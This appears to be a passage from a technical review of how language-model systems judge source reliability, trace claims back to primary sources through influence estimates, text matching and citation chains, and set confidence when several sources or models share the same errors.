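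The researchers found that existing models made limited use of these labels. They therefore had GPT-3.5 explain the correct answers with reference to the labels, and trained smaller models on these explanations. The table shows the share of correct answers on two of their tests. In the time-sensitive test, 80% of the documents were irrelevant or outdated. In the misinformation test, a four-option multiple-choice news quiz, 75% of the articles were fake.

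| Method | ChatGPT, time-sensitive | ChatGPT, misinformation | Mistral 7B, time-sensitive | Mistral 7B, misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 57.9% | 23.1% | 59.8% | 20.4% |
| Labels in the prompt | 67.3% | 40.8% | 67.9% | 31.5% |
| Low-credibility documents removed | 76.9% | 29.1% | 80.0% | 22.3% |
| Training with labels | not tested | not tested | 83.5% | 61.3% |

Pan and colleagues argue that labelling documents is better than discarding them, because a filter may remove useful information. Their trained model beat every filtered one. But the untrained models did better with filtering than with labels on time-sensitive questions, and worse on misinformation. On the misinformation test, filtering left both models close to the 25% they would have got by guessing. The filter had probably removed many of the real articles too, since a reliable source could still get a low label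 if it was only weakly relevant.

Better relevance labels would help considerably. When the researchers gave high labels to exactly the documents that contained the supporting evidence, a trained seven-billion-parameter model's average score on three other tests rose by 14.4 points. Because those labels marked relevance, the gain does not show how much the model would benefit from better information about truthfulness.

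### Voting by estimated reliability

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, weigh sources outside the language model. Their system searches each source separately and has the model answer from that source's documents alone. It estimates each source's reliability by running a version of the truth-discovery loop on a set of test questions. For a real question, it takes a weighted vote among the answers from the four most reliable sources that have relevant documents.

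A source with an estimated accuracy of *w* gets the weight *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. In one example, three of six sources gave a start date for the eighth season of the television series *Shameless*. Two gave November 2018, which a simple majority would have wrongly chosen, but their estimated accuracies were 0.26 and 0.32, for a combined weight of 1.48. The third gave the correct date, November 2017, and had an estimated accuracy of 0.89, for a weight of 4.34.

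The model's answer has to come from the source. Otherwise, the source gets credit or blame in the vote for something it does not contain. When Llama 3 8B received only irrelevant documents, it still gave the correct answer 26% of the time, evidently from its parametric knowledge. A filter that compared each answer with the documents reduced this to 4% by replacing unsupported answers with "I don't know".

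The researchers tested the system with nine artificial sources. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and each had documents on about 60% of the questions. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on one set of general-knowledge questions.

| Bad sources | Ordinary retrieval | Majority vote | Estimated reliability | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
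| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

The estimates worked almost as well as knowing the true reliabilities, even with seven bad sources out of nine. But the test made the bad sources easy to identify, because their wrong answers were drawn independently and at random from nine possibilities. Two good sources covering the same question agree on the right answer 81% of the time, while two bad ones agree on the same wrong answer only 9%. If the bad sources had copied one another, their shared errors would have made them look reliable. The experiment therefore shows that voting can handle many careless sources, but it doesn't test the Pennsylvania problem.

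Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a breaking-news account by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, compared with true values of 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738. The politicians' claims came from a fact-checking website, so other pages had probably already discussed them. The researchers warn that specialised topics have fewer references to check against, which would be a problem when checking claims about a county court's filing rules.

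### Background checks on outlets

A single score doesn't explain why a source deserves trust. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) instead proposes giving models a short written description of each outlet's ownership, funding, political leaning and failed fact-checks. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 such descriptions from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website, and tested whether models could write similar ones.

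One experiment tested the usefulness of background checks with ten questions about controversial subjects or known misinformation, each paired with two disagreeing documents. GPT-4 answered from each document separately, once with a background check written by GPT-3.5 and once without, which gave 20 pairs of answers. Eleven researchers in related fields compared the answers in each pair. They preferred the one written with a background check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the other in 26, with 29 ties. They also rated the answers with checks as less misleading, at 1.57 on a five-point scale compared with 2.58 for those without. These ratings come from a small group of specialists and don't measure accuracy.

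The checks were incomplete. GPT-3.5 with Google search recovered 26.1% of the facts in the human-written descriptions and contradicted 6.3%. A perfect copy of those descriptions would have scored only 84.1% for recall, because the automatic scoring made mistakes. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) repeated the test with a fixed collection of web pages and newer models, and none of the models recovered more than 30% of the facts. GPT-5 mini recovered 27.8%, but contradicted fewer facts than most of the others.

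A background check also relies on sources that may be wrong. Schlichtkrull points out that checking those sources would require further background checks, and so on without end. A user therefore has to trust some sources from the start.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

The models in most of these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested some stronger models that can reason before answering. On questions that came with both accurate evidence and plausible misinformation, GPT-5 was right 61.5% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6%. These models date from 2025, and the study did not examine how they ranked different types of source.

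The researchers also found that models relied too much on whichever document came first. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised documents about different things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured influence on the summary. With about three documents per question on average, an even share would have been roughly a third. A developer can reduce this problem by asking each question with the documents in several orders and averaging the answers.

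Reasoning helps only if the model acts on its conclusions. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested 12 models on problems where an outside source, such as a calculator or another agent, proposed an answer. They also asked the models separately to judge whether the proposed answer was correct. In logic puzzles, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. Longer deliberation made this less frequent in one model.

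Shao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could weigh reports almost perfectly when the prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how they depended on one another. A current model might therefore do well if other software grouped the documents and supplied reliability estimates. For checks on individual claims, the results from Kawada and Kellis suggest having the model check each proposed answer in a separate step and having software exclude those that fail, instead of relying on the model to act on its own verdict.

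### Who sets the ranking

All of these methods need some judgment about which sources deserve trust. A fixed hierarchy, such as government above newspapers above individuals, is practical because a developer can publish it and anyone can check whether the system follows it. If no number of anonymous posts can outrank an official record, flooding the web with copies of a post achieves nothing. Law already uses such rankings, with a constitution prevailing over a statute and a statute over a regulation.

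Reliability varies within each type of source and from one subject to another. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* about atomic submarines. A ranking that always put newspapers above individuals would have wrongly placed *Pravda* above Oppenheimer. The researchers consider trust in institutions generally good, but they warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that official accounts can drown out marginalised people who know better. For example, a police department's report about its own officers is an official source, but the department has a stake in what it says.

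Judging each claim separately avoids these problems in principle. The Pennsylvania bar associations' joint opinion would get high reliability for what the associations advise and lower reliability for the penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, which it misreports. The kind of mistake a source tends to make also matters. Suppose a blog is right 90% of the time, and when a rule is voluntary, it calls the rule mandatory 9% of the time and says AI use is banned 1% of the time. Its report of a mandatory rule favors "mandatory" over "voluntary" by 0.9/0.09, or 10 to 1. Its report of a ban would favor "banned" over "voluntary" by 0.9/0.01, or 90 to 1, so no single trust score for the blog can represent both.

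Judging each claim separately takes much more information, though, and makes the model more likely to believe well-written falsehoods. A reasonable compromise is to start with published reliability estimates for each source and subject, and let direct evidence about a claim override them. Repetition alone should not count as direct evidence. The model would then trust a court's order over any number of blog posts about what the order requires, but not over a later notice that the judge had withdrawn it.

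Someone still has to choose the starting estimates. If developers leave the choice to the model, they adopt whatever preferences it learned in training. Users can't see these preferences, and Khan and colleagues found that they can't easily be switched off with a prompt. Using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check means adopting the judgments of its volunteers instead. Calculating the weights in separate software, as Hwang and colleagues do, at least lets the developer display them. A lawyer who distrusts a website could then lower its weight and see whether the answer changes.

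## Tracing a claim to its primary source

Reliability estimates can tell a system how far to trust Paxton's entry on Pennsylvania, but only the courts' own rules can show whether the entry is right. Tracing a claim can mean looking for any of three things:

- *Cause*: the training documents that led the model to give its answer.
- *Statement*: the documents that state the claim.
- *Authority*: the document that can settle whether the claim is true.

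The documents that led a model to make a claim, the documents that state the claim, and the documents that can settle it may be entirely different. If a model answers from its weights that Pennsylvania lawyers must disclose their use of AI, it might have learned this from hundreds of pages about disclosure rules in other states. Paxton and Twinladder state the claim, but neither has the authority to settle it.

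### Estimating which documents caused an answer

The direct way to find a cause is to remove a document from the training corpus, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

1. Compute the answer's gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each weight would change the training penalty for that answer.
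2. Compute the gradient of each training document in the same way.
3. Correct for curvature, meaning how quickly the gradients change as the weights move.
4. Score each document by how well its gradient matches the answer's.

With *g* for a gradient and *H* for the table of curvatures, the score is

influence = *g*(answer) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(document).

Suppose a model has only two weights and the curvature correction makes no difference. The answer's gradient is (3, 4), and three documents have gradients of (6, 8), (4, −3) and (30, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives scores of 50, 0 and 90. The third document scores highest only because its gradient is so large, as often happens with long documents. Dividing each score by the product of the two gradients' lengths gives 1, 0 and 0.6, so the first document now ranks highest.

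Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied TrackStar, a refined gradient-based tracing method, to a model with eight billion parameters. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, they ranked all 365 million passages of the model's training text by estimated influence. The index of gradients took up 87 terabytes even after compression.

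"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" compares TrackStar with two search methods that ignore the model. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, while Gecko ranks them by how close their meaning is to the query's. The paper measures a retrieved passage's influence by how much the probability of the correct answer rises after the finished model is trained on that passage for one more step.

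| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar without curvature correction | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but much worse at finding passages that change the model's answer. Another model judged which passages stated the fact, and its error rates of 11% to 13% are too low to explain the gap. In a separate test on Wikipedia, sentences known to state a fact raised the fact's probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

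Many influential passages support an answer indirectly. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a California professor who shares his first name. For a question about another man's native language, the most influential passage said he was born in Amsterdam, so a model could guess Dutch. Even for moderately common facts, only about 40% of the ten most influential passages stated the fact.

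The researchers also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, the top ten passages included one that supported the model's answer, and many of these answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom while the answer key placed it in Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. The remaining wrong answers look more like guesses than errors repeated from a source, although TrackStar also missed supporting passages for about half of the true facts.

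The extra training step shows what a passage would teach the finished model, which may differ from what originally taught it the fact. A model that learned early that Munich is in Germany has little to learn from another page containing that fact. However, the influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so this difference may be smaller in today's largest models.

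*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked influence estimates by retraining small models. The researchers trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that name was very common. The first model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested, and the second failed on only 261 of those. The second model may have guessed the other 400 or so from related facts, or the filter may have missed some wordings.

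For the 261 facts that depended on the removed text, at most 26% of the ten sentences ranked most influential mentioned both parts of the fact. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of changing the data. A developer can use a high influence score as a lead, but would need to retrain the model to confirm it.

### Matching an answer to training text

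Finding documents that contain the same words is much cheaper. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for OLMo models, whose training data are public:

1. For each position in the answer, find the longest run of tokens that also appears word for word in the training data. Discard runs that lie inside longer ones.
2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each run, and keep the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favors long runs with unusual words.
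3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25 by their relevance to the question and answer.

The first step is fast because the tool has sorted every stretch of the training data alphabetically, so the longest match for a phrase is always next to where the phrase itself would go. The tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

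In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found documents with the same words. A user can open the original web page and judge whether to believe it. A false sentence can match as easily as a true one, and Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused or supports the answer.

The ten consecutive words that Google's answer shared with Paxton's post are the same kind of evidence, and rewording would have hidden the connection. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports this weakness in code, where renaming variables broke long matches into short pieces that many documents share. Matches can also miss the part of an answer that matters most. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral questions, 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's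 reasoning and only about 1% in its decision.

### Training a model to cite its training documents

A developer can also train the model to name its sources. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 artificial documents. Each document contained facts about several invented people and had an identifier made from their surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

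The model first trained on all the documents with their identifiers. It then practised answering questions and citing the right identifier, using only half of the documents. The researchers tested it on the other half, which it had trained on but never practised citing.

When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. With random eight-digit identifiers, the figure was 39.8%. Putting the identifier only at the start or end of a document worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document instead of the individual facts. But a single identifier at the end worked if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

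Repeating the identifiers increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The method also needed several copies of each document, each with its sentences in a different order. Each fact appeared in only one original document, so the model never had to choose between sources.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, trained models to cite Wikipedia articles, web pages and research papers by title. When they added each title to the end of its document's text, a seven-billion-parameter model answering questions about research papers cited correctly only 2.4% of the time. The researchers then had other models write additional training text. Some of it consisted of questions about facts in a named document, and some consisted of answers that combined several documents and cited each one. This raised the figure to 32.6%, but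 the added text was seven times as long as the original collection.

GPT-4.1 scored far higher than the smaller model on its answers to the same questions, but none of its citations matched the expected document. The citation comparison favors the smaller model because it had trained on the titles and could cite only titles from the collection. Only one paper per question counts as correct, so a citation to another paper with the same finding counts as wrong.

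Better training might raise these figures, but a model that learned the Pennsylvania claim from Paxton's post could cite the post accurately and still be wrong about the law.

### Following citations to the original

To find the document with authority, a person or a research agent (a model that searches and reads in several steps) can follow the citations:

1. Write down the claim, including whom or what it covers, when it applies and how certain it is.
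2. Open the cited text and find the passage that bears on the claim.
3. Compare the wording and scope, and note anything that has changed.
4. If the passage cites another text for the claim, open that one and repeat the comparison.
5. Stop at a text that cites nothing earlier. Check that it reports its own evidence or makes the rule itself.
6. Find out whether anyone has since amended, overruled or retracted it. Lawyers use citators for this, and scientists look for retraction notices.

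Paxton's entry fails at the fifth step because it cites no source and Paxton can't make rules for Pennsylvania's courts. The next move is to search the courts' own publications for the rule. In science, the original paper shows what the researchers measured, but it may take other studies to establish whether the effect is real.

Suppose a model cites Sindlinger and colleagues for the claim that keyword search is better than influence estimates at finding the documents from which a model learned a fact.

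- *First hop*: Sindlinger and colleagues write that TrackStar did worse than BM25 at retrieving examples that state a fact. The model's answer has changed "state" to "learned from". They cite Chang and colleagues for this result.
- *Second hop*: Chang and colleagues confirm the narrower statement. But the passages TrackStar found had about 2.5 times as much effect on the model, which contradicts the answer. The experiment also covered only simple facts and one collection of English web text.
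- *End of the chain*: Chang and colleagues made these measurements themselves, so their paper is the primary source for the comparison.
- *Later changes*: The paper first appeared in 2024 and was a conference paper by 2025, so a careful reader would check the figures in the later version. Sindlinger and colleagues also ran their own comparison. Influence estimates beat BM25 at finding sentences about a fact when the ranking used the difference between a correct and an incorrect statement. BM25 improved substantially when the ranking used the correct statement alone.

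A quick check would have missed the error, because the cited paper does contain a sentence about BM25 doing better. The last step is to note that even the narrower claim depends on how the documents are ranked.

### Whether citations support an answer

Most tests of AI citations check the cited source but don't trace the claim any further. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A link can show at most that the source exists.

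SourceCheckup, described in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), tests whether the web pages a model cites support its medical claims. A model writes a question from a medical text, and the model under test answers it in two or three sentences with web addresses for its sources. The software then splits the answer into separate medical facts and has a model check whether the cited page contains each one. When GPT-4 did this check, its verdicts agreed with doctors' 88% of the time.

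*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025; journal version) concluded that models still had serious limitations in producing trustworthy references. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, working links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even when the model used retrieval.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could trace an excerpt to the original news story (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, original publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. The excerpts were easy to trace with an ordinary Google search, which returned the original among its first three results every time.

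The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. Some invented links, and some cited syndicated or copied versions of the article. A copy may fully support an answer, but the test also required identifying the original publisher. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones.

Tests of research agents have mainly measured whether the cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two such tests. On 100 advanced research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. If errors were independent, all the citations in a five-citation report would be correct 29% of the time at the lower rate and 73% at the higher. On DRACO, a 2026 test based on real requests to the search company Perplexity, the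 best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

*LaunderBench* goes further back along the citation chain. It gave twelve models sets of five pages about an invented claim, varying only the citations so that the pages all depended on either a single origin or two independent ones. The table shows results for five of the models, out of 100 sets of each kind.

| Model | Presented the claim as established, one origin | Presented the claim as established, two origins | Identified the single origin when asked |
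|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 | 100 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 | 91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 | 17 |

GPT-4.1 could usually identify a claim's single origin, but it still presented the claim as established in 89 cases. Only the first three models in the table changed their answers substantially when the citations changed. The other seven models behaved more like GPT-4.1 or Haiku.

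An agent can also lose the result of a trace when it passes its work on. In another experiment, GPT-4o recognised 97 of 100 weak or circular chains when asked directly. When it answered from its own summary, without the pages, it presented 76 of the 100 claims as established. Attaching its verdict to the summary as a separate label reduced this number to 3. A research system should therefore store the result of each trace in a fixed field. However, when a weaker model mislabelled some chains as independent, the models that received those labels nearly always repeated the mistake.

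No published benchmark seems to test whether an agent can start with a claim, search the live web, reach the primary source and check that it still stands. *LaunderBench* supplies all the pages and shows every citation, while the Tow Center's test started with an excerpt from the original. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) labels 61% of the sources behind its reference answers as primary, but uses these labels to audit its own tasks. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored the quality of 3,996 sources that AI systems cited, which doesn't show where each claim came from.

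Counting the primary sources an answer cites would be a poor substitute for tracing its claims. In a study of AI search and party politics, *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) argues for citing parties' own pages when describing their policies, but warns that parties may present only their good side. A website's name is also a weak guide to whether a source is primary. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and USA Today together received 20% of 61,212 citations. A YouTube video could be a recording of a court hearing or a stranger's opinion about it.

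### Retracted papers

A trace can reach the right paper and still fail if the journal has retracted it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web search the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. All the papers had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs, so the models had a good chance of having learned about the retractions.

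GPT OSS 120B classified 82% of the papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 88%. Their explanations often cited the lack of any sign of retraction in the title and abstract, as if the models had searched only the text provided. The models did have some relevant information, because all three correctly flagged the same 14 papers as retracted, when less than one would be expected by chance.

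Given the titles and abstracts of ordinary articles, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of about 48,800 usable answers. Across the three models, a "retracted" answer was therefore about 260 times as likely for a retracted paper as for an ordinary one. But if only one paper in 1,000 has been retracted, a paper that a model flags still has only about a 21% chance of having been retracted. A "not retracted" answer barely lowers the odds that a paper has been retracted, with a likelihood ratio of 0.85.

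Even correct answers often came with wrong reasons. Gemma correctly identified a paper on near-ambient superconductivity as retracted, but gave "issues with data fabrication" as part of the reason. The passages Thelwall quotes from the journal's notice say that the paper misreported where the materials came from, which measurements the researchers made and how they processed the data. They also mention doubts about the electrical resistance data, but not fabrication, which is a more serious charge.

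Models are also poor at finding the problems on their own. When Thelwall asked three models whether ordinary published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, all three flagged most of the articles, and Gemma flagged nearly all of them.

The models did much better when the text included a retraction notice. Three articles in the ordinary set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models recognised this in eight of nine answers when they had the full text. A developer can therefore have software look up each cited paper in a retraction database and attach the result before the model reads the paper. The software also has to match copies to the original, because an archived version from before the retraction has no warning, and a Wikipedia article that relies on it may not have one either.

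## Setting confidence when sources share an error

A trace may end without reaching a primary source, or take too long to run for every question. The system then has to decide whether to give an unconfirmed answer and how confident to be in it. Errors shared across sources are the hardest case, because a model can repeat the same error every time without any sign of uncertainty.

### Calibration and the Brier score

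A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct, just as it should rain on about 80% of the days for which a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

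Brier score = Σ(*p* − *y*)² / *N*.

Lower is better, and a model that states 50% for everything always scores 0.25.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions several times each and never changes its answers, 20 of which repeat an error that its sources share. If it states 100% confidence in every answer, each wrong answer gets a penalty of 1, and the average penalty is 0.20. If it states 80% confidence in every answer, each right answer gets a penalty of 0.04 and each wrong one 0.64, for an average of 0.16. The 80% figure is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a reader tell which 20 answers are wrong.

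Now suppose that a provenance check flags 25 answers that trace back only to pages citing no source, and that 15 of these are wrong. Of the other 75 answers, 70 are right. With a confidence of 40% for the flagged answers and 93% for the rest, the score is

[10 × 0.6² + 15 × 0.4² + 70 × 0.07² + 5 × 0.93²] / 100 = 0.107.

The gain comes from telling right answers from wrong ones, which researchers usually measure with AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for either flat confidence and 0.81 with the check. A developer would have to estimate the 40% from earlier questions, and an estimate from 25 answers would have a 95% interval of about 21% to 59%.

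### What repeated sampling can detect

A common way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined this by comparing meanings instead of wording. They sampled ten answers to a question and had software group those that implied each other. If a share *p* of the answers falls in each group, the semantic entropy is

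−Σ *p* ln *p*.

Semantic entropy is 0 if all ten of a model's answers to a question mean the same thing and 0.67 if they split six to four between two meanings. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording.

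The researchers excluded errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data were wrong. As Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Sampling can reveal that a model has learned two versions of a fact. But ten samples from one model all come from the same source, and if nearly all the model's training documents contained the same error, the samples probably will too.

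Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this gap by sampling 15 answers per question and separating the errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent ones. The low scores on consistent errors follow almost by definition, since an error that never varies has zero entropy. More worryingly, larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones.

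High agreement can have causes other than false training data. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which students asked GPT models difficult science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Using the level of agreement as the model's confidence gave a Brier score of 0.42, much worse than stating 50% every time. Shuffling the answer options showed that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models.

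Rewording the question catches some errors that repeated sampling misses. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked two small models the same questions in up to 30 phrasings. They call an error a confabulation if no rewording corrects it, while Farquhar and colleagues had used that word for errors that vary at random. These persistent errors made up 36% of wrong answers. When one of the prompts allowed the models to say "I don't know", the share fell to 4%, because the models expressed uncertainty at least once about most of these errors. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining errors. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged.

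Kim and colleagues did not separate facts the models had never learned from falsehoods they had learned well. A model will probably answer "I don't know" more readily in the first case, so allowing that answer may do little to reduce propagated errors.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) explains how a model can produce false statements even if every training document is true. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how often a new question will be about a fact that never appeared there. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

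The proof, which extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), assumes a limited form of calibration, in which the model's probabilities match frequencies in its training text. Such a model may not be calibrated to the truth, because it also reproduces the errors in that text.

Developers then train models further, and Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests reward guessing at this stage. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

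*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the researchers list it as 2.

In the 100-question example, answering everything earns 80 points under ordinary scoring, and declining the 25 flagged questions earns 70. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, answering everything earns 80 − 60 = 20 points, and declining the flagged questions earns 70 − 15 = 55.

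Kalai and colleagues list false training data ("garbage in, garbage out") as a separate cause of error but don't analyze it formally. They note that later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions. Better scoring can teach a model to decline to answer when its confidence is low, but does not itself lower the model's confidence in a claim that all its sources repeat.

### Whether different models share errors

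A second model can help detect a model's errors if it has not learned the same ones. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B got consistently wrong. They used this difference to improve a detector that predicts a model's errors from its internal activity, by also giving the detector the activity of another model reading the answer. This raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B's consistent errors on science questions.

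Other studies found much more overlap in errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong.

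These results are compatible because Tan and colleagues measured how often a second model fails on the same open-ended question, while the Colombian figure covers only models that had already failed and had a few wrong options to choose from. Models can also share fabrications. According to *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), 55% of the invented modules in a test of Rust code came from more than one model, but only 25% of other invented items did.

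Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept. If the models accept false claims at rates *a* and *b*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share is

*ab* + ρ √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.36, the two models accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving the error rates instead lowers it to 4.2%. A more accurate checker can therefore help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

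Their experiments with 15 open models fit this pattern. Using classifiers that read the models' internal activity, they found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But joint acceptance of false claims was only slightly lower for models from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% for the same family), and with another type of classifier it was higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). When they used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

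They also tested asking a model about both a claim and its opposite, a check that needs no answer key. A model that accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one. However, the check can't detect an error when two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one. Two models that had learned Paxton's entry, for example, would both accept that Pennsylvania has a statewide mandate and deny that it has none.

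### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use several models to judge which of two responses is better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so by the formula for effective independent sources, they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

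Stronger judges made more similar errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Shared training text could be the cause, but the experiment did not identify the cause.

The effective number of judges measures how precise an average is, not how accurate a majority vote will be. Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five weaker ones and got the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges, but the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while three strong judges alone were right 93.3% of the time. The judges rated responses rather than checking facts, so the correlations may not carry over to questions about court rules.

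An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails, and voting cannot recover a right answer that no model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. The estimate rests on only 17 problems.

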